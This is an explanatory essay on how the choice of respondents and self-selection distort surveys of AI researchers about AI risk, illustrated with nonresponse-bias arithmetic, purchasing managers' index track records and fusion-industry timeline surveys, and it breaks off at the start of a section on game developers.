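# Who answers surveys of the AI industry about safety, and how far their forecasts can be trusted

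## What these surveys measure and how the choice of respondents changes the result

Sentiment surveys collect opinions, moods or expectations rather than measured facts. Trade bodies, professional societies, companies and academics regularly conduct them among people who work in a field. In artificial intelligence they often concern safety, including whether the people who build the technology think it could do great harm and how soon they expect machines to do most human work. The results tend to reach the public as a single line, such as this invented example: "40% of AI researchers fear a catastrophe". AI Impacts, a research group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, has published results that are easily shortened in the same way.

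Anyone who cites these surveys as evidence about the future assumes three things: that the answers reflect what the respondents believe, that the respondents represent the industry, and that the industry can predict events. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true. A researcher who has never thought much about catastrophe may tick "10%" to mean "unlikely, but who knows", and might have given a different number if the question had been worded slightly differently, so the answer is a poor record of even that person's view. Careful answers from an unusual group of people describe only that group. If every AI researcher in the world replied honestly and after reflection, the survey would measure exactly what AI researchers expect, but only a comparison with later events could show whether they were right.

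A survey's target population is everyone the result should describe. For "AI researchers", that could be everyone who has published a paper on machine learning, or only the technical staff of AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The sampling frame is the list of people the organisers invite, such as those who published at a few large conferences. Members of the target population who are not on the list cannot answer. The response rate is the share of those invited who answer, and the respondent composition is the mix of groups (employers, roles, countries, views) among those who do.

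Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, often because of what they think about the subject. Every voluntary survey has some of it. When organisers use a convenience sample, for example by posting an open link or handing out forms to whoever is at an event, they have no sampling frame and can't calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. Online panels of volunteers often publish a "response rate" anyway. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018) point out in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness* that such panels usually divide the number of answers by the number of panel members invited, which leaves out everyone who never joined the panel.

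### What a low response rate allows

Suppose that a survey invites 1,000 AI researchers, that 150 answer, and that 60 of the 150 say they fear a catastrophe. The response rate, r, is 15% and the headline figure is 40%. How far that figure lies from the share among all 1,000 depends on what the silent 850 would have said. The error that arises when those who answer differ, on the question asked, from those who do not is nonresponse bias, and the survey methodologist Robert Groves gave the usual expression for it in 2006:

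bias of the respondents' mean = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

If 40% of the 850 people who did not respond are also worried, the bias is zero, whether the response rate is 15% or 1%. If only 190 of them (about 22%) are worried, the bias is 0.85 × (40 − 22), or about 15 percentage points, and the true share is 25%. The organisers know the response rate but not how much respondents and non-respondents differ. A low response rate increases the bias that any difference causes, but it is not evidence that a difference exists.

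It is easier to form a view about the size of the bracket by thinking about how people behave. Let worried researchers be k times as likely to answer as unworried ones, and let o be the observed share of worried people among the respondents. If the true share is p, then for every unworried answer there are k × p / (1 − p) worried ones, and solving for p gives

true share = o / (o + k(1 − o))

The table applies this to the 60 worried answers out of 150. The middle columns show the response rate that each value of k implies for each group.

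| k | Worried people who answer | Unworried people who answer | True share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1.5 | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 19.5% | 13% | 31% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 18% |

The error can run in either direction. People who fear the technology may be especially willing to respond, which would make the headline figure too high. But enthusiasts also like to talk about their work, and worried employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs. If those effects are stronger, k is below 1 and the headline figure is too low. k can't be calculated from the survey alone, because it depends on the views of people who didn't respond. In the table, a moderate difference in willingness to respond, 19.5% against 13%, moves the result by nine points. An error of that size matters if the claim is "two in five" but hardly matters if the claim is that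 worry is common in the field.

A reader can set limits on the true share without assuming anything about k. If none of the 850 researchers who did not answer are worried, the true share is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If all of them are worried, it is 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. These are the worst-case bounds, and the distance between them is always 1 − r, here 85 points. With a response rate of 60% and the same 40% of worried answers, they would run from 24% to 64%. The true share must lie within these bounds, but they are not very informative, since the lower one requires that every worried researcher answered and that k was above 10. A reader who thinks k almost certainly lies between two-thirds and 2 can narrow the range to between 25% and 50%, but this depends on a belief about people's motives that does not come from the survey.

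In 2008 Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 959 estimates from 59 surveys for which they could work out the error, and found very little correlation between response rate and nonresponse bias. Many survey researchers took this to mean they could stop worrying about response rates. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the same data and found that whole surveys also differed in how biased they were. According to the commentary *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), they gave each survey a composite bias score, and these scores correlated with the response rate more strongly than the single estimates had, though the strength of the correlation depended on how they built the score. Brick and Tourangeau concluded that response rates predict bias rather badly but are "far from irrelevant".

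A later analysis by Cornesse and Bosnjak, which pooled 69 papers, is consistent with that verdict. It found that surveys with higher response rates were more representative on two measures: how much response rates varied between different kinds of people, and how far respondents' traits differed from an outside benchmark such as official statistics. The link was weak, with the response rate accounting for about 8% of the variation between surveys on the first measure and about 2% on the second.

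The most reassuring evidence comes from *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025), which examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. Response rates fell by seven or eight percentage points a decade, but bias did not grow. The paper measured bias by the share of women among married respondents in two-person households. That share should be close to half, so a sample that differs from half by more than chance has missed more of one sex than the other. Between a fifth and a quarter of the surveys failed this test, but failures did not become more common as response rates fell. This is a good test of fieldwork but a limited guide to surveys of AI researchers. All 776 surveys drew random samples of whole national populations, and their response rates were typically around 50% or 60%. Also, a person's sex has little to do with whether they want to answer a general social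 survey, whereas fear of AI may have a lot to do with whether they want to answer a survey about AI.

A survey can be accurate on some questions and biased on others. Pew Research Center compared American telephone polls that had low response rates with high-response surveys conducted in person. The polls closely matched the in-person surveys on party allegiance and religion, but overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation in the past year by about 16 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that people who join organisations are also more likely to answer surveys. Similarly, a survey of AI researchers could misrepresent their worries even if it got their countries and job titles right.

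The National Academies found no proof that a higher response rate automatically reduces bias, and noted that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people may even increase it on some questions. The effect depends on who the additional respondents are. If the true share of worried researchers is 25%, and 70 of the next 100 answers come from worried people, the response rate in the example rises from 15% to 25%, but the share of respondents who are worried rises from 40% to 52%, further from the true share.

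### Why more answers do not cure it

Sample size has a strong hold on intuition, and for random samples the intuition is sound, since the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out what happens when people select themselves. The starting point is that the gap between the average of those who answered and the average of everyone equals the covariance, across the whole population, between answering and the value of the answer, divided by the fraction f of the population that answered. Rewriting the covariance as a correlation gives a product of three terms:

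error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, and σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population. The equation is true of any data set by algebra, provided that the recorded answers are accurate. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero. When people choose whether to respond, nothing ensures this, and even a tiny ρ can cancel the benefit of a large sample.

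Meng's own example was the 2016 American presidential election. From a large academic election survey, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation this small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, have the same average squared error as a random sample of about 400. The reported margin of error shrinks as the number of answers grows, but the bias stays, so a larger survey makes a wrong estimate look more certain. Meng called this the Big Data Paradox.

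*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) tested the accuracy of three online surveys of American adults against the official count of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey recruited Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey received about 75,000 a wave. The third, by the news outlet Axios and the polling company Ipsos, received about 1,000 from a panel run by Ipsos. Ipsos recruits the panel by post from a list of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to members who lack them.

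By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey was 17 points too high, the Census Bureau's 14 points and the Axios-Ipsos poll about 4. The official figure fell inside the margin of error in 10 of the 11 Axios-Ipsos waves and in almost none of the Census Bureau's. By April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers were worth fewer than 10 answers from a random sample. A follow-up on Indian data, *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), found that a survey with a median of 25,000 answers had an effective sample size of 2.

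Small surveys are not always accurate. Bradley and colleagues also looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure. The Axios-Ipsos poll did well because of how Ipsos recruited its panel members, and a poll of 1,000 volunteers from an open link would not have had that advantage.

In the invented survey of AI researchers, if worried people are twice as likely to answer (k = 2), ρ is about 0.15, and the 150 answers contain as much error as a random sample of eight. If the organisers instead invite 20,000 researchers and collect 3,000 answers, with the same response rate and the same k, the conventional margin of error shrinks from about eight points to less than two. However, the estimate is still centred on 40% when the truth is 25%, and the survey is still only as accurate as a random sample of eight. With k at 1.5, it is as accurate as a random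 sample of 25. An organiser who has money for either 20,000 invitations or persistent follow-up with a few hundred randomly chosen researchers learns more from the follow-up, if it reaches people of all opinions.

### When the mix changes between two surveys

Many sector surveys run every year, and their organisers lead their press releases with the change since the last survey. Subtracting one year's result from the next may not cancel out bias, because each survey has its own mix of respondents. The part of a change that comes from a different mix, rather than from respondents changing their views, is called a composition effect.

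For a survey that divides its respondents into groups, the change between two waves splits exactly into two sums:

change = sum of (change in a group's share × the group's average answer) + sum of (the group's average share × change in its answer)

The averages are taken over the two waves. The first sum is the composition effect, and the second is the part that comes from different answers within groups. Suppose that in the first wave 60% of the respondents work at universities, where half are worried, and 40% work at companies, where a quarter are. The total is 40%. In the second wave, 40% work at universities and 60% at companies, and worry has risen by five points in both groups, to 55% and 30%. The total is still 40%, because the composition effect is minus five points and the change within groups is plus five. People who read only a press release reporting "no change" would not learn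 that both groups have grown more worried. If nobody's views had changed, the new mix alone would have lowered the total by five points, to 35%.

The composition effect belongs in the result if the field itself has changed, for example because companies have hired half its researchers away from universities since the last wave. It should be discarded if the mix of respondents changed only because the organisers bought a different mailing list.

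The best-documented case comes from election polling. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) examines the 2012 US presidential campaign, in which Barack Obama lost his lead over Mitt Romney in the polls after performing poorly in the first televised debate. In one pair of Pew Research Center polls, Obama led 51% to 42% in September and was tied with Romney at 46% in early October. The same polls asked people how they had voted in 2008. Between the two polls, the share who recalled voting for Obama fell from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, rose by five points. The debate may have changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, but more likely the October poll reached a different mix of people.

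Two separate polls cannot show which of those explanations is right, because no one appears in both. Gelman and colleagues therefore used a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. They put questions to Xbox users every day for the last 45 days of the campaign, and 83,283 people answered at least once before the debate. Respondents gave their party allegiance and 2008 vote when they first took part. When the researchers adjusted each day's answers for age, sex, race, education and state, support for Obama dropped by six points after the debate, much as in the ordinary polls. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote, the drop shrank to between two and three points. For about two weeks, Democrats had been less inclined to answer. Only 0.5% of people who took part in both the week before and the week after the debate switched from Obama to Romney.

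A third data set supports this. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, paid a fixed panel to answer every week, and about 80% of its members replied, so the mix of respondents could change little. Obama's support in the panel showed only small swings, with a low of 51% after the debate. Over the same period, his share in Pew's polls fell from 55% to 48%, counting only the two main candidates.

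In AI too, a frightening product launch, a resignation in the news or a public quarrel about risk may change what researchers think, and it may also change which researchers respond to a survey. Either change will produce a swing between two waves with different respondents.

The Facebook and Census surveys overstated how fast vaccination rose as well as its level. Bradley and colleagues note that this could happen even if people's willingness to respond never changed, because the same difference in willingness between groups produces a larger error as the trait linked to responding becomes more common. The formula with k reproduces this effect. If worried people are always twice as likely to answer as others and their true share rises from 10% to 25%, the survey will show a rise from 18% to 40%, which is 22 points instead of 15.

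### What reweighting repairs

Analysts usually correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. In the simplest version, they sort respondents into groups, such as university staff and company staff, average the answers in each group, and combine those averages, weighted by each group's share of the population.

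Suppose that half of 1,000 invited researchers worked at universities and half at companies. Of the 150 who responded, 90 were from universities, 45 of them worried, and 60 were from companies, 15 of them worried. University staff were therefore 1.5 times as likely to answer. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the overall share who are worried from 40% to 37.5%. This simple adjustment fully corrects the imbalance between employers, but it assumes that within each group, the people who answered resemble those who did not. If worried people were twice as likely as others to answer in both groups, the true shares would be 33% at universities, 14% at companies and 24% overall. Reweighting would then have removed only 2.5 points of a 16-point error, and the rest could not be detected from the survey data.

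The vaccine surveys show the same effect in real data. The Census Bureau weighted its answers by education and race, both of which are correlated with vaccination, yet its estimate in late May 2021 was still more than ten percentage points too high. Bradley and colleagues then took a March wave of the accurate Axios-Ipsos poll and weighted it only by age and sex, as the Facebook survey had been. The poll's error rose from one percentage point to two, while the Facebook survey's error was 11. Most of the difference came from who had entered the sample, which the weights could not correct. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance was part of the cause, but neither the Census Bureau nor the Facebook survey had recorded it, and the law forbids the Bureau to ask about it.

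Weighting can also widen the margin of error, because the result depends more on the few respondents who are counted many times over. If the weighting removes little bias, the estimate can end up worse than before.

Under good conditions, reweighting can correct much of the bias in an unrepresentative sample. The Xbox panel was 93% male and two-thirds of it was under 30, but after adjustment Gelman and colleagues came close to the actual result, 52% of the two-party vote for Obama. It helped that the panel was large enough to still include more than 5,000 women, and that the researchers had recorded the trait that drove people's willingness to answer before the debate could affect that trait. A 2008 exit poll also gave them a reasonable idea of how the trait was distributed among voters. According to *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence*, by Cornesse, Blom and colleagues,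 any conclusion about the wider population drawn from a sample of volunteers depends entirely on this kind of model for its validity.

Surveys of AI researchers can usually correct for some of the differences between respondents and the whole field. Organisers with a list of conference authors can look up each person's employer, country and number of papers, and weight the responses by all three. They can also ask respondents how much they had read about AI risk before the invitation arrived, which is closer to the motive for responding. But they can't weight by those answers without a trustworthy figure for how much the whole field has read.

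## Purchasing managers and fusion companies: forecasts from trade-body surveys

Weighting a sample to resemble its field doesn't make the people in that field better at prediction. Few industry surveys have run long enough, or asked about near enough events, for anyone to check their answers against what happened. One exception is the purchasing managers' index of the US Institute for Supply Management (ISM), a professional body for people who buy materials and parts for companies. Economists have compared the index with official statistics for decades. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body for companies that hope to sell power from nuclear fusion, asks when something will happen for the first time, which is much closer to what AI researchers are asked.

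### How purchasing managers' answers become an index

*Using the Purchasing Managers' Index to Assess the Economy's Strength* (Koenig, 2002) describes the questionnaire that ISM sends every month to purchasing and supply executives at more than 400 American manufacturers. The executives report whether new orders, production, employment and inventories at their own firm have risen, fallen or stayed the same since the previous month, and whether suppliers are delivering faster or slower. No question used for the index requires an amount or a forecast.

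For each question, ISM computes

index = percentage answering "higher" + ½ × percentage answering "same"

If 120 of 400 executives report higher production, 200 the same and 80 lower, the production index is 30 + 25 = 55. A reading of 50 means that as many firms report a rise as a fall. For deliveries, "slower" replaces "higher", since suppliers tend to fall behind when demand is strong. ISM also adjusts each index for the time of year.

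The headline figure is a weighted average of five of these indexes. In 2002 new orders counted for 30%, production for 25%, employment for 20%, supplier deliveries for 15% and inventories for 10%. With readings of 55, 53, 48, 52 and 47, in that order, the headline figure would have been 51.9. ISM has since weighted the five equally, which would make the figure 51.0.

Economists call this a diffusion index because it measures how widely a change has spread, not how large it is. It also ignores firm size. If the 80 firms with lower production account for half of all output and cut theirs by 4%, while the 120 growing firms account for a fifth and raise theirs by 3%, total output falls by 1.4% but the index is still 55.

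The index is popular mainly because it comes out early. ISM publishes it on the first business day of the following month, about two weeks before the US Federal Reserve reports industrial production. The first official estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) comes a month after the quarter ends. ISM also makes few revisions beyond a small yearly update to the seasonal adjustment.

### How well the index tracks the economy

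Koenig fitted equations that turn the index into a growth rate. For the period from late 1983 to mid-2002, the result for manufacturing was

factory output growth = 0.61 × (index − 46.6) + 0.09 × change in the index

where growth is an annual rate in per cent and the index is a quarterly average. A steady reading of 52 therefore implies growth of 3.3%. The typical error was 3.25 percentage points, so at that reading there was still roughly a one-in-six chance that output had fallen. The matching equation for GDP implies growth of 3.4% at a reading of 52, with a typical error of 1.9 points. The index accounted for 45% of the variation in factory output growth and 33% of the variation in GDP growth. Koenig measured these errors on the same data that produced the equations, so errors on new data would probably be somewhat larger.

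A harder test is whether the index adds anything to other early statistics. Koenig combined it in an equation with the jobs, retail sales and industrial production figures that a forecaster would actually have had within a week of the quarter's end. For 1980 to early 2002, the index still helped. A one-point rise in the latest month's index went with about a quarter of a percentage point of extra GDP growth, and the equation's typical error was 1.5 percentage points. Lahiri and Monokroussos (2013), in *Nowcasting US GDP*, repeated the exercise with much larger data sets. They found that ISM's indexes improve estimates of the current quarter's growth when they arrive at the start of a month, ahead of other monthly figures. An earlier draft (Lahiri and Monokroussos, 2011) was more guarded, reporting "some evidence" that the indexes can help. Tsuchiya (2012), in *Is the Purchasing Managers'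 Index useful for assessing the economy's strength?*, found the index useful for predicting whether industrial production will rise or fall.

The equations estimate growth in a quarter that is under way or has just ended, before the official figure comes out, which is hardly forecasting in the ordinary sense. Even the most forward-looking question, about new orders, gives little advance notice, since Koenig found that the new orders index does not systematically move ahead of the production index. Koenig's article contains one real forecast, of the Federal Reserve's target interest rate three months ahead. With inflation, unemployment and job growth held constant, an index five points higher went with a rate a quarter of a percentage point higher three months later. The rate is set by a committee that can also see the index.

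By ISM's formula, a reading below 50 means that more firms report declines than gains. Yet factory output was flat at a reading of about 47 (the 46.6 in the equation), and GDP was flat at about 40, so the answers are more pessimistic than the output figures. Analysts can correct for this bias without knowing its cause, because they have hundreds of monthly readings to compare with official figures. ISM makes a similar adjustment when it says that a reading above 42.5, sustained over time, generally means that the whole economy is growing.

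Subtracting a bias works only while the bias stays the same, and the index's bias has changed. Before the 1980s, the index responded too weakly at first when output sped up or slowed down. Koenig offers two speculative explanations for the change. The first is that the panel may have become more representative as it grew from about 225 firms in the early 1980s to nearly 400 in 2002. ISM had tended to pick large, established firms, and if smaller firms adjust production faster, a panel with too few of them will lag behind the sector. The second is that firms learned to control their inventories more tightly.

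### When two panels disagree

The data company IHS Markit, now part of S&P Global, publishes a competing index with almost the same formula. It surveys around 800 manufacturers, selected by detailed sector and workforce size, according to its *U.S. Manufacturing PMI; Upturn in New Business Quickens to Sharp Rate* (2018). In September 2019 this index rose to a five-month high while ISM's fell. IHS Markit's *Explaining manufacturing survey divergences* (2019) attributes the gap mostly to the choice of firms and questionnaire design. According to that paper, ISM's answers come largely from big multinationals, while IHS Markit's come from a representative mix of firm sizes.

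The explanation is plausible because multinationals depend more on foreign customers, so when exports weaken and demand at home holds up, a panel of multinationals will look worse than the sector. A proper test would need ISM's individual answers sorted by firm size. The disagreement was also smaller than it appeared in headlines, because IHS Markit's output figures still showed a decline when averaged over three months, as S&P Global (2019) acknowledges.

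ISM's index had erred in the other direction in 2017, when it ran too high. Models that used it and similar surveys often put growth in the second half of that year at an annual rate of 4% or more. Growth for the full year was 2.3%, according to IHS Markit's *Successful use of 'soft data' in nowcast models will depend on choice* (2018). Koenig's equation could have produced the same mistake, since it implies GDP growth of 4.2% when the index holds steady at 55.

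S&P Global (2025) calculates that, over 23 years, the correlation with official factory output was 0.69 for its own output index and 0.61 for ISM's. The indexes therefore account for 48% and 37% of the variation in official output. S&P Global sells the index that did better, but the official series is public and others can check the calculation. If the figures are right, a better-chosen panel gives noticeably better results, but a lopsided one is still useful.

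The index's longest apparent failure comes mostly from how ISM labels its readings. ISM calls any reading below 50 a contraction. By that rule, manufacturing contracted in 36 of the 38 months up to December 2025, when the index stood at 47.9, according to the Institute for Supply Management's *ISM Manufacturing PMI Report December 2025*. Three years of real contraction would have left the sector much smaller, yet the Federal Reserve's production index for August 2025 was only 0.3% below its high of October 2022 (Haver Analytics, 2025). Koenig's equation, fitted more than twenty years earlier, converts a steady reading of 47.9 into growth of 0.8% a year, which is close to what happened. Anyone who interpreted the index using its track record would therefore have expected stagnation rather than the slump the label implied.

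A month's label as growth or contraction can also change later. In September 2024, the Institute for Supply Management's *Manufacturing PMI® at 47.2%* (2024) reported contractions in 22 of the previous 23 months. The December 2025 report includes the same period in a run of 26 consecutive contractions, so the one month of growth now counts as a contraction, presumably because of a seasonal update.

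### When fusion companies expect to supply power

No company has yet sold electricity from nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Since 2021 the Fusion Industry Association has asked every fusion company it can find when the first fusion plant anywhere will deliver electricity to a grid. The table combines the counts in the association's reports with press accounts of the 2021, 2022 and 2026 editions.

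| Edition | Companies taking part | Answers to this question | By 2035 | In the 2030s or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | not given | not given | 83% |
| 2022 | 33 | 27 to 30 (implied) | 18 (60% to 67%) | 93% |
| 2023 | 43 | 40 | 26 (65%) | 35 (88%) |
| 2024 | 45 | 37 | 26 (70%) | 33 (89%) |
| 2025 | 53 | 45 | 24 (53%) | 38 (84%) |
| 2026 | 56 | not given | not given | 71% ("by the 2030s") |

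From 2023 on, the last column includes answers up to 2040, because the questionnaire offered five-year ranges. The first row is also less certain than it looks. *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s* (Banks, 2021) reports that 23 of at least 35 known companies took part, and that the other dozen were at an early stage or working in secret. In slides from December of that year, the Fusion Industry Association (2021) gives 18 out of 31.

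The association has several times presented these results as a sign of rising confidence. The foreword to the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2023* (2023) says that companies were increasingly confident and that 25 expected grid power before 2035, up from 18 the year before. (The count of 25 seems to leave out one company that answered "before 2025".) The foreword acknowledges that more companies had responded, which may account for the entire rise. Nuclear Engineering International (2022) reports a figure of 93% from the 2022 edition. If between 18 and 33 companies answered, that percentage is possible only with 27 to 30 answers. The 18 companies were therefore 60% to 67% of those who answered in 2022, compared with 65% in 2023. Holland (2024), in *The Global Fusion Industry*, a presentation by the association's chief executive, shows the 88% from 2023 under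 the heading "Growing Confidence", although the 2022 figure was 93%.

A year later, the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2024* (2024) stated in its foreword, "We have not seen timelines slip", which was fair on the figures up to then. This steadiness is meaningful because fusion has a reputation for always being twenty years away, whereas a fixed forecast date gets closer each year. But "the 2030s" covers ten years, so a company could move its estimate from 2031 to 2039 without affecting the headline.

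Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, the share of companies expecting fusion power in the 2030s or earlier fell by only five points, but the share expecting it by 2035 fell from 70% to 53%. Eight new companies joined in 2025, which could account for part of the change. Three newcomers with late dates would be enough to produce the five-point fall. The larger fall is harder to explain this way. Even if all 37 earlier respondents had repeated their answers and all eight newcomers had named a date after 2035, the share would have dropped only to 26 out of 45, or 58%, rather than 53%.

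Companies' answers about when they will deliver power from their own plants also suggest that the newcomers don't explain the change. In 2024, 25 of 35 companies (71%) gave a date up to 2035, and in the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 31 of 41 (76%) did. If the newcomers had been young firms with distant plans, that share should have fallen. More likely, some companies grew doubtful about the industry while keeping their own date, or different companies answered the two questions.

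The two sets of answers from 2025 are hard to reconcile. A company that expects to supply power by 2035 must also expect the first plant to do so by then. Yet 31 companies expected to supply power by 2035, and only 24 expected the first plant anywhere to do so. The association notes that different companies answered different questions, and eight of the 53 skipped the question about the first plant. The answers are consistent only if at least seven of those eight were among the 31.

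The companies may have given forecasts when asked about the first plant and targets when asked about their own. That would explain why the answers about the first plant changed and the answers about their own did not, but no one outside the association can check this without seeing each company's answers side by side.

Whether fusion companies have grown more confident since 2021 depends on what "by the 2030s" means in the 2026 survey. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that they have, comparing the new 71% with "over two-thirds" in 2021. But the 2021 figure covered only companies that named the 2030s, and including those that expected power sooner raises it to 83%. If the 71% includes every date up to the end of the 2030s, as the phrase suggests, it is the lowest share in the survey's six years and 13 points below 2025.

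Turnover could explain most of that fall, but only under extreme assumptions. Six companies joined in 2026 and three withdrew, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). If all six newcomers named a date after 2040, the three that left had all named an earlier one, and every other company repeated its answer, the share would be 35 out of 48, or 73%.

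Withdrawals cause a less obvious problem in every edition. Companies that fail stop answering, so each year's average comes from those that still have a reason to be hopeful. Three companies had folded or merged into others by 2023, and one had given up its plans for a power plant by 2024.

### The respondents' stake and the dates already missed

Almost every known fusion company takes part, so nonresponse is a small worry. The difficulty is that the survey covers only companies, and people who think fusion power is fifty years away rarely start a company to sell it. Researchers in public programmes do not answer the survey, and those programmes were working to a slower schedule when the first survey came out. Banks reports that Britain expected its prototype plant to operate in the 2040s, and that ITER, the large international experiment in France, will supply no electricity at all.

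These companies also need money. In 2025 the median company that answered said it needed about $700 million more to bring its first plant online, and the needs of all respondents added up to $77 billion, eight times what the industry had raised so far. The association publishes a profile of each company with its name and often the date of its pilot plant, so a company that gave a date of 2055 would be telling its investors that they might wait decades for a return. The association exists to promote fusion through advocacy and education, and 29 of the 33 companies in the 2022 survey were members. Respondents therefore have a reason to name an early date and none to name a late one, though none of this shows that anyone answered dishonestly. The association says openly that the data are self-reported.

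Many of the dates also depend on funding. According to the 2024 foreword, the industry will miss its targets if funding grows by only $1 billion a year. Investment has since risen well above that, to $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). A company that misses its date can still say, perhaps correctly, that the money came too late. A date that depends on funding is closer to a plan than to a forecast, but the survey reports both in the same chart.

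Some of the companies' target dates have now passed. In the 2023 profiles, Electric Fusion Systems, with five employees, gave 2023 for its pilot plant, and LPPFusion, with four, gave 2025. At the start of 2026, Yurman wrote in *What Will 2026 Bring for the Fusion Energy World?* that no fusion company had yet got more energy out of a machine than it put in, so neither plant can have worked as intended. Better-funded companies have also fallen behind schedule. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which had raised more than $2 billion, said in 2023 that its demonstration machine, SPARC, would operate in 2025, but it was still building SPARC in early 2026, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for 'Holy Grail' of Clean Energy*. General Fusion aimed to break even, with as much energy out as in, by 2026, but Physics World now gives 2028 for the programme's completion.

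These misses should not count for too much. Only the earliest dates can be checked so far, and they come disproportionately from the boldest companies, so a tally made in 2026 will look worse than one that covers every date. A delay of a year or two to SPARC is also compatible with grid power in the mid-2030s. On the survey's main question, only one answer, "before 2025", has proved wrong so far, and the rest can't be scored for years.

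### Whether a stake makes experts optimistic

Evidence from other energy technologies suggests that people with a stake do not always err in the same direction, so readers cannot apply the same discount to all their forecasts. In 2013 Laura Díaz Anadón, Gregory Nemet and Elena Verdolini pooled three surveys in which American and European experts had estimated what nuclear fission power would cost in 2030. After allowing for differences between the surveys, they found that experts from industry expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and experts from public institutions 14% higher. American experts' median estimates were 22% below those of Europeans.

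So the people who sold reactors were more pessimistic than the academics. One possible reason is that they had watched real projects run over budget, while the academics were thinking about designs. Fusion companies have not built any power plants, so they have not had the same chance to learn from experience.

Differences of this size make the mix of experts important. If a panel goes from one-quarter industry experts and three-quarters academics to the reverse, its average cost estimate rises by about 15%, even if neither group's estimates change.

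Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Verdolini and Anadón later compared past expert forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019, in a paper published in PNAS in 2021. They also tested simple models that extend past trends, for example by assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer. Both methods usually underestimated how fast costs would fall.

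Forecasts about fusion have historically erred in the opposite direction, toward optimism. In its 2024 foreword, the association recalls newspaper headlines from the 1960s and 1970s that put fusion just around the corner, and attributes the delay to the difficulty of the problem and to funding that never arrived. Perhaps experts underestimate both how quickly industry can improve an existing product and how long it takes to make a new one work at all. The evidence here is too limited to establish that, but it is enough to rule out a single correction for "expert optimism". The method that did better in the comparison, extending past trends in production costs, can't be used for fusion because it has no such cost history.

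### Reporting a fact and predicting an event

The purchasing managers probably have the better record because they report recent facts about their own firms, the panel is fairly stable, and their answers can be checked against official statistics every month. The two surveys differ in all of these ways, and also in what respondents have at stake, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters, though some of the details help to separate the effects.

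Knowing one's own firm is not enough to make a survey answer accurate. Fusion companies also answer questions about themselves, and several have missed dates that were only two or three years away, despite full access to their own designs and budgets. Purchasing managers have the added advantage of reporting on events that have already happened, since a firm can look up whether its orders rose this month.

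Companies in the fusion survey also report how many people they employ and how much money they have raised. Their answers are probably a decent guide to both, although the same people, with the same interests, answer the forecasting questions. In 2025 the companies reported 4,607 employees and projected 18,200 by the time they build their pilot plants. An outsider could check the first figure against company records, but the second depends on machines that do not exist yet.

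A stable panel seems helpful but not essential. ISM's panel has nearly doubled since the early 1980s and probably still leans towards large firms, yet its index remains useful, though its correlation is somewhat weaker than its rival's. The fusion survey grew from 23 companies to 56 in five years. If it had kept the same 23, readers could tell whether a shift in the forecasts came from companies changing their minds or from a change in which companies answered, but they would still not know whether 2035 was a good estimate.

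Checking forecasts against outcomes may matter most, because it makes up for a survey's other faults. Purchasing managers' answers are biased, but economists have measured the bias by comparing the answers with decades of output figures. If fusion companies' dates are too early by a steady margin, nobody can estimate that margin until a plant delivers power, and by then the forecast is no longer useful. Interim milestones are the nearest substitute. A record of every company's stated dates for prototypes, first plasma and break-even, including companies that later folded, would show within a few years how late companies typically reach these milestones. Readers could then adjust the more distant dates, though cautiously, because building a prototype and running a power station are different tasks.

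AI researchers who predict the year when machines will outperform people at every task are in much the same position as the fusion companies. They are more like the purchasing managers when they report what AI systems did for their own work last month, but they still need some record to answer accurately, as a firm has for its orders.

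## Game developers on generative AI, 2024 to 2026

Video game developers already work alongside generative AI, tools that produce text, images or code on request. In early 2024, 18% of respondents to a long-running survey of the games industry expected these tools to have a negative impact on the industry. In November 2026, 55% said the tools were having a negative impact. Between the two surveys, the organisers reworded the question, moved to new software and sought new kinds of respondents, so part of the rise may not reflect a change in opinion.

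### Who runs the survey and who answers

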